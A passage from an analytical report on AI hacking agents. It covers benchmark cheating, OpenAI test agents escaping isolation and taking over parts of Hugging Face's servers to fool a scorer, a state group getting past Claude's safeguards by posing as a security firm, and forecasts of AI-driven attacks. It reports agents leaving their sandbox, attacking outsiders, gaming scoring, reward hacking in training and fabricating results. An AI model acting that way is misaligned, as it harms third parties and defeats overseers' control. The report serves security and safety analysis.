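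An operator needs an agent that can tell a useful detour from a reckless one, but none of these studies measures that ability. They record whether an agent broke the rules, but not how often breaking them would have brought a real attacker closer to the goal.

### What shortcuts do to test scores

An agent that finds the answer online gets credit for a hack it didn't perform. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in search of a benchmark's solutions. Cheating can raise the success rate by at most the share of runs that involve it, and by that much only if every attempt to cheat succeeds on a task the agent would otherwise have failed. At the rates AISI detected, a score not checked for cheating could be up to 14 percentage points too high for GPT-5.4 and 8 for Mythos Preview, or more if the monitor missed some cheating.

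Differences of a few points between models are therefore hard to trust unless somebody has read the records. Shortcuts at these rates can't explain the largest gains in this period. AISI says its staff review the records behind its published capability results by hand and know of no successful cheating in them. It also says cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Failed shortcuts can also make a score too low, because they use up tokens the agent could have used on the task.

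Cutting off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, prevents many shortcuts and protects outsiders. It also removes tools and information that a real attacker would have, so the test may understate what an agent could do.

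## Real intrusions carried out by AI agents

Unlike the ranges, the networks targeted in real intrusions have users, old systems and people who can respond. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face without human direction and took control of parts of its production network. The attacks the NCSC has seen since September are cruder. They are fast and cheap, but noisy and reliant on familiar weaknesses.

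| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | European Commission, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude | Mostly an unreleased OpenAI model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | Not disclosed |
| Human direction | People did an estimated 10% to 20% of the work | None | Not disclosed |
| Reported reach | Attempts on about 30 organisations | Administrator-level access to several groups of servers | Not disclosed; several services went offline |
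| Who noticed | Anthropic, which runs the model | Hugging Face, using AI-assisted monitoring | The Commission |

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company's threat intelligence team had identified and disrupted. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the findings in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently.

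If an agent does a share $a$ of the work, the same people can cover up to $1/(1-a)$ times as much, which is 5 times at 80% and 10 times at 90%. This assumes that the agent creates no extra work, but Claude fabricated some of its results, so an operator would have to check its reports before relying on them. Suppose an operation would take people 100 hours and the agent does 90 of them. If checking its results takes another 10 hours, the gain falls from tenfold to fivefold.

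The share of work a model does is also a poor measure of its autonomy. A person who only picks the targets and approves the riskiest steps does little of the work but supplies much of the judgement. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a 2025 model could handle most of the routine work in an intrusion, but weak evidence that it could have run one alone.

Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group used a model that Anthropic hosts. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers would avoid that kind of detection.

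A smaller team may have been enough a few months later. According to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a single operator used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks. This account is only weak evidence because it comes from an unsigned wiki.

### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the large exploit-building benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which supplied their software packages. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online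 and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from their first server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

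One GPT-5.6 Sol agent got into a production server, but Hugging Face's permissions stopped it from going much further. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never became part of the product.

According to a post-mortem described by SANS, a security training organisation, the Hugging Face attack was the first publicly documented attack by a fully autonomous system. In earlier cases a person had at least supervised the agent. The attack was also unusually sophisticated, since most of the other models that reached real systems during tests that summer used basic methods such as exposed credentials, as Martin noted in September.

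### Thousands of failures and hundreds of agents

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. A later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions that investigators recovered from a four-and-a-half-day period, an average of one every 22 seconds. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking benchmarks.

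Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. If at least 8,800 failed, and each failure had independently carried a 0.1% risk of ending the campaign, the agents would almost certainly have been stopped early:

$$0.999^{8{,}800} \approx 0.00015$$

The campaign had at least a 50% chance of surviving that many failures only if each failure had no more than about a 1 in 12,700 chance of ending it. It survived partly because the agents worked from an outside machine that Hugging Face could not watch, so many failures would have been invisible to the company. The attack still shows that an agent's success rate per action matters little when failures have almost no consequences.

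Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an improvised message board inside Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, although Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular.

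By the morning of 12 July, all the main coordinators that the investigators identified had finished their runs, while other agents carried on using the shared messages. The case therefore doesn't show that any one agent kept a plan in context for four and a half days. The message board served as an external memory, much like the one that improved PentestGPT v2, except that the agents built it themselves. They still duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict.

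About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators' records include 1,074 agents of the internal model that used the message board and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. By these rounded figures, about 60% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The models were similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the internal one to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may explain why it took part more often and got further. The agents were not all active at the same time, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

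### An attack based on a false belief

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They hoped Hugging Face's data would help them get past that check.

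The check did not exist, so hundreds of agents had spent days attacking a company because of a wrong assumption. Their activity fell off partly because they found nothing that helped them fool the scorer. OpenAI writes that the agents completed their objectives. They did break in and take benchmark files, but if Wijk and colleagues are right about the motive, the attack failed at its main purpose. The agents' technical skill had improved much more than their judgement about whether the attack was worth making.

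Tasks that the agents could not solve seem to have pushed them towards cheating. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Both findings fit the other incidents, in which agents turned to unauthorised methods after permitted ones had failed.

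OpenAI also found that the internal model had learned some of this behaviour in training. Agents had sometimes earned reward by using parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and such probing became more common during one training run.

Other software around the model may help a great deal. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the scaffold and instructions from Codex, its coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the original rate. This supports the engineering-gap view of poor judgement, at least for operators who want an obedient agent, though a criminal would choose different instructions.

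Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it requested only a simulation. This limited the damage. The agent may have been acting cautiously, but it could equally have been checking what it had permission to do.

### Alarms that did not stop the agents

Hugging Face noticed the attack when a language model that sorts its security alerts connected several signals. The agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its response in July was slower.

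OpenAI's monitoring had detected its own agents even earlier. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a group of agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July, agents overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. OpenAI found that the agents had taken it over, repaired the flaws it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not connect its models with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

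These agents were evidently noisy, but noise alone did not stop them. The same was true in the experiments with AI defenders on a simulated business network.

Noise can also make recovery harder. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover benchmark code from real malicious software. The company ran AI agents over its logs to reconstruct what had happened, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had to use the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests containing real attack code.

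### The rise in attacks since September

On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. On 24 November, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post about attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are scaffolds originally written for authorised security testing. Martin (2026) later reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors.

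The NCSC attributed the low cost largely to freely available frameworks combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It named Artex as the framework attracting the most attention and listed five others. Compared with people working without such tools, the frameworks were faster, searched more exhaustively and learned immediately from failed attempts.

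The agents exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools they ran gave a typical attacker no new capability. According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), the agents quickly tried one internet-facing service after another. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold that an agent or a person could use later. The NCSC thought good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

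Martin gives no counts for either date. The September remark is a journalist's observation about cyberattacks in general, while the November one is an agency's assessment of attacks that involved AI. AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply without much change in the total if existing attackers switched to AI tools. Investigators may also have become better at recognising agents once they knew what Artex looked like.

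### The European Commission

The attack on the European Commission is the best-known case linked to Artex. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reports that the Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but would not name the tool or say who was responsible.

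The news organisation POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool as Artex. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, adds that the FBI had warned a week earlier that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. Operators can often run the same scaffold with different models, so knowing the scaffold doesn't reveal which model they used.

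The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Associated Press's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reports that some digital tools were still offline on 19 November. But the Commission had taken down several services itself as a precaution, so the length of the disruption is a poor measure of how far the agent got. Regnier knew of no ransom demand, and investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole. He declined to estimate the scale of the attack or confirm that it was over.

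The case shows that an attack with a free AI tool can force a large institution to shut down services. It provides almost no evidence about whether agents have become more reliable, because the Commission has not disclosed which model was used, what role people played or how many attempts failed.

### What published cases leave out

Investigators can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, and people notice noisy attacks more often. Let $q$ be the share of attacks that are noisy, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the chances of detecting a noisy and a quiet attack. The share of detected attacks that are noisy is then

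$$\frac{q\,d_1}{q\,d_1+(1-q)\,d_2}$$

The NCSC's finding that AI attacks are easy to detect is reliable for the attacks the NCSC has seen, but it doesn't establish that quiet attacks are rare, because quiet attacks are less likely to be detected. For example, if defenders detected 80% of noisy attacks and 10% of quiet ones, two-thirds of the detected attacks would be noisy even if only one attack in five was. If half of all attacks were noisy, the figure would be 89%.

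Deciding which attacks involved AI introduces another bias. Investigators may recognise an agent by its speed and the huge number of things it tries, so they could easily mistake a slower, more selective agent for a person.

Field reports also don't include the number of organisations attacked, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. An agency that hears about 10 victims may not know whether agents attacked 20 organisations, a 50% success rate, or 1,000, a 1% success rate. An increase in incidents could come from better agents or from more people running the same agents more often.

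Victims and developers decide what to publish, and they have their own interests. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign describes misuse of its product but also promotes the company's ability to catch such misuse. OpenAI gave outside investigators much more access than usual, including over a thousand full records, but it set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the start of their scope, but virtually all the data they reviewed was from 7 July or later.

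They also relied heavily on AI for their analysis, using about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made errors and may have presented the agents' reasoning too charitably. The broad facts are secure because Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's records support each other, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

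### Ranges and the field compared

The Hugging Face intrusion agrees with the range results on chaining and specialist knowledge. On Zero Energy, models found a route that nobody had planted. In July, they had already done something similar on a real network, using flaws unknown to the software's makers. The real attack also started from an isolated test environment and had to cross the internet, which the Zero Energy test did not include. But the attack involved hundreds of agents, so it doesn't show that a single agent could have done the same.

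Attacks by criminals and state groups lag well behind what the newest models have done in tests. On 24 November, the NCSC described agents that exploited only known weaknesses, and a week later it warned about models that had broken into AISI's hardest range. The two posts are compatible because AISI tested the latest closed models with their safeguards off, whereas many attackers use open-weight models, which have trailed closed ones by about half a year. Attackers also have little reason to look for new flaws while known ones still work, so the absence of new flaws in these attacks is weak evidence that the agents couldn't find any.

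Success against poorly protected organisations is also little evidence of how AI agents would do against defended ones. The Hugging Face intrusion is a better test, since the company had working detection and still lost control of several clusters. But the model that did most of the damage was never available to the public, and no published attack by outsiders has matched what it did.

AI agents were noisy both in the experiments with defenders watching and in the NCSC's observations of frameworks used by real attackers. The experiments used one attacking model and one company's scaffold, but the NCSC's observations cover several frameworks, so the noise is less likely to be a quirk of one scaffold. The NCSC warns, however, that future frameworks may prioritize stealth.

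## How earlier predictions of limits have fared

The NCSC's warning about stealthier frameworks is a forecast, and people have been publishing forecasts about hacking agents for nearly three years. Their record helps show how far to trust claims about the remaining weaknesses. In the cases below, forecasters usually underestimated what agents would soon be able to do and overestimated how quickly attackers would use those abilities. The remaining limits mostly concern stealth and defended targets, which researchers have hardly tested.

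### Choosing the cases

To qualify for the table, a statement must have been made by a government agency, AI developer or research group after the start of 2024, and must be specific enough for later evidence to count against it. Paul J and Steer's remark that the limits they listed in March 2026 "aren't permanent barriers" doesn't qualify, because even years without progress could not disprove it.

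Several of the claims come from two NCSC assessments, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). Two others come from a dispute about GPT-4. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent running on GPT-4 could break into software through known flaws. The security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the study's conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024).

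| Date | Who | Claim | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | NCSC | More advanced uses of AI in attacks are unlikely before 2025 | Simulated attacks by models from 2024 | Held |
| January 2024 | NCSC | Over two years, AI will give attackers little or no help in moving between machines | The 2025 espionage campaign | Probably wrong for state groups |
| January 2024 | NCSC | Over two years, AI will give novices moderate help with malware and exploits | RAND's experiment with chatbots | Probably a little early |
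| April 2024 | Rohlf | Agents cannot exploit known flaws on their own | Newer models | No longer true; the dispute about GPT-4 is unsettled |
| April 2024 | Fang and colleagues | Agents find it extremely hard to identify a flaw without a description | Searches for unknown flaws in 2026 | No longer true of the best models |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | The Hugging Face intrusion | Wrong about agents; right so far about attackers |
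| May 2025 | NCSC | AI will improve existing techniques, not create new kinds of attack | Attacks seen up to November 2026 | Right so far |
| November 2025 | AISI | The time horizon for hacking doubles every 8 months | Later models | Too slow |
| Early 2026 | Deng and colleagues | Better tools and prompts cannot overcome the need for invention, defenders' traps or campaigns lasting weeks | Zero Energy, for invention only | Better models have weakened the first barrier; the others are untested |
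| March 2026 | AISI and the NCSC | AI attacks set off alerts that good monitoring could catch | A few tests with defenders | Stands, but barely tested |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Rivals will need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Wrong |
| June 2026 | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance | AI will transform cyber operations within months | Attacks seen up to November 2026 | Early, then partly confirmed |
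| Before November 2026 | AISI | Zero Energy will hold for a long time | The first models AISI tested | Wrong |

The share of failures in the table is not an error rate, because failed forecasts attract attention and these cases are not a random sample. Axios reported Anthropic's estimate in an article about how fast its lead was disappearing, and AISI's chief executive revealed the institute's expectations for Zero Energy only after two models had solved it. Either forecast might have gone unreported if it had come true.

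### What GPT-4 could do in 2024

Fang and colleagues collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that the target has not yet fixed. Most were in web software. The agent's scaffold, only 91 lines of code, gave the model a terminal, a browser, web search and the public description of each flaw. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts, while nine other models exploited none. But GPT-4 was unreliable, succeeding in only 40% of its individual attempts, or about 46% on the 13 flaws it could exploit.

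Rohlf noted that the data set was small. Two months earlier, in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), he had disputed another paper by the same researchers, though he accepted that automation could lower costs for both attackers and defenders.

The study's design is another reason for caution. The agent could search the web, so it may have found published attack instructions. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised how to exploit those, but the agent could still have looked them up. The researchers also withheld their prompt from the public version for ethical reasons, so others could not easily repeat the test.

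Newer models can write exploits for recently patched flaws on their own. In a later test, Anthropic gave 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for 8 of the flaws without human help. Firefox is a much harder target than most of the software in the 2024 study. The result contradicts the title of Rohlf's post as a general statement about agents, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4 worked out its exploits or copied them. Rohlf was judging a particular study rather than forecasting what later models would do, so it would be unfair to count his post as a failed prediction.

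Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws when they took away the descriptions, and they concluded that finding a vulnerability was extremely challenging. Their figures suggest that exploitation became harder too. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws when it had the descriptions, but only one of the five it correctly identified without them.

Researchers expected planning software and helper agents to improve hacking agents' results. Two months later, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reported that teams of agents could exploit flaws that nobody had described to them.

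By 2026, single models could find unknown flaws in large numbers, and outside checks confirmed that most of Mythos Preview's serious findings were real.

A lack of computing power may explain part of the old limit. GPT-4 used about 350,000 tokens per run, less than a hundredth of the 50 million that AISI now allows on its harder puzzles. However, many models from that period levelled off early when evaluators gave them more tokens, so a larger budget alone would probably not have overcome the limit.

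### The NCSC's forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC uses the same fixed terms for probabilities as other British government analysts: "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. About three in ten of the events that an accurate forecaster calls unlikely should therefore happen. When one does, it is evidence for a forecaster who said 70% over one who said 30%, but the likelihood ratio is only 7 to 3.

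The NCSC's forecast that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025 held up well, at least for hacking agents. The best model from around mid-2024 finished fewer than 2 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. The NCSC had assumed no major breakthrough in AI and advised readers to keep reviewing that assumption.

The NCSC was less accurate about which attackers would benefit. It expected AI to give state groups minimal help with lateral movement (going from one machine to others in the same network) over two years, and to give novices none. Its rating for state groups was probably too low, since Anthropic estimates that Claude did most of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign. That estimate covers the whole operation, not lateral movement alone.

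The NCSC expected AI to give novices moderate help with malware and exploits, starting from a low base. In RAND's experiments, chatbots from 2025 did not clearly help novices, and agents that could do the work for them arrived just after the NCSC's two-year forecast period ended. Based on puzzles alone, the NCSC was right about the direction but expected the change slightly too soon.

In its May 2025 forecast, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027, and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. The forecast proved wrong about what agents could do in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction. It still holds for criminals and states, because no published attack by either has matched that intrusion. The NCSC also warned in the same assessment that technical surprise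 was likely.

The NCSC's forecast about methods has done better. It expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and deceiving people. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with one of four familiar methods, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. These figures cover all attacks, with or without AI, so they are only weak evidence about AI-assisted attacks.

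### A lead and a test that did not last

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones about as often as Mythos Preview and did better on a range of CTF tasks.

Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, so one could argue in defence of Anthropic's estimate that GPT-5.5 had not fully matched it. That would delay the match by only a few months. By September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement, GPT-6 Astra was completing CyScenarioBench scenarios twice as often as Mythos Preview.

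The estimate was still a reasonable extrapolation. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, which is within Anthropic's range. A rival that stayed on the trend would have needed about that long to catch up, but OpenAI was also ahead of the trend.

When the estimate proved wrong, attackers did not immediately gain the same abilities. Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reserved the less restricted versions of its models for vetted defenders.

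AISI's expectation for Zero Energy proved wrong even faster. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on 1 December that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had not published a date beforehand, so nobody can say how far off it was. Part of the problem was that the best models changed while AISI was building the range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, so the same range might have held for a while if AISI had finished it in July, when that model came out. AISI has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test models from other companies.

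### Alarms about a surge in attacks

Forecasts of harm have tended to err in the other direction. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would fundamentally transform cyber operations within months, not years. Martin noted in September that no matching rise in attacks had appeared. None had appeared by 3 November either, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC reported a marked rise three weeks later.

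The Five Eyes warning was right about one part of the transformation, since the first large change was in finding and fixing flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

Attackers who rely on open-weight models also have to wait for those models to catch up. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach abilities comparable to those of the Astra models during 2027. A warning based on the newest closed models can therefore be correct even if the attacks come months later.

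Some warnings are hard to check. In January 2024, the NCSC said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years. It added that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks can increase for other reasons, so to test the forecast, the NCSC would need to count the attacks that involved AI and estimate how many would have happened without it.

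### Limits that few tests could have refuted

Most of the failed predictions about agents concern knowledge, task length or the ability to carry out a whole attack. Evaluators measure these on nearly every leading model, so they notice quickly when a limit disappears. They seldom measure stealth, so claims about its limits can persist after they become false.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a reported limit has since disappeared. If tests would detect its disappearance 90% of the time and have not done so, that chance falls to about 9%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. A claim's survival is therefore strong evidence that the limit remains only if the claim has been well tested.

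The claim that AI attacks are noisy is closer to the second case, though some evidence supports it. OpenAI's models improved greatly at other tasks while their scores on Irregular's evasion tests hardly changed, and real attackers' frameworks were still noisy in November. The NCSC also thought attacks by the models that solved Zero Energy would probably be detectable, but nobody was watching that network, so the result can't confirm this. Anthropic's Firefox test also leaves the question open, since Anthropic treats finding targets, delivering an exploit and avoiding detection as separate steps.

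Defended targets vary more, and agents do not fail against all of them. Agents have already beaten automatic protection on Zero Energy, and Hugging Face lost control of several clusters even though its detection worked. Agents might still usually fail against people who notice them early and respond quickly, but the few experiments with active defenders used older attacking models and gave mixed results.

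Deng and colleagues described three barriers for AI hacking agents: the need for real invention, defenders' traps, and long campaigns. The first looked as fundamental as the other two, but better models weakened it within months. This is a reason to doubt that the other two will last, though no one has yet published a test of a leading model against them.

### The forecast to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026, extends the agency's projections to 2028. In its annual review, released the same month, the NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals.

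Other NCSC forecasts also emphasise scale over new methods. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, the NCSC predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an earlier judgement that attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

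All of these forecasts could come true without agents becoming quieter or more independent. A noisy ransomware attack in which a person chose the target would fulfil the first forecast, if investigators could establish that the malware used AI. The forecast about states is harder to check, because "routinely" has no agreed threshold and governments keep many intrusions secret.

Horne's warning of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months will be easier to judge. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant. If the NCSC keeps the same definitions, next year's figures will show whether incidents rose, but not how much of any rise was due to AI.

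The NCSC also expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. It warns that they will need investment and clear direction to use it. Monitoring helps only if defenders notice an intruder in time, so agents that learned to avoid detection would weaken this advantage.
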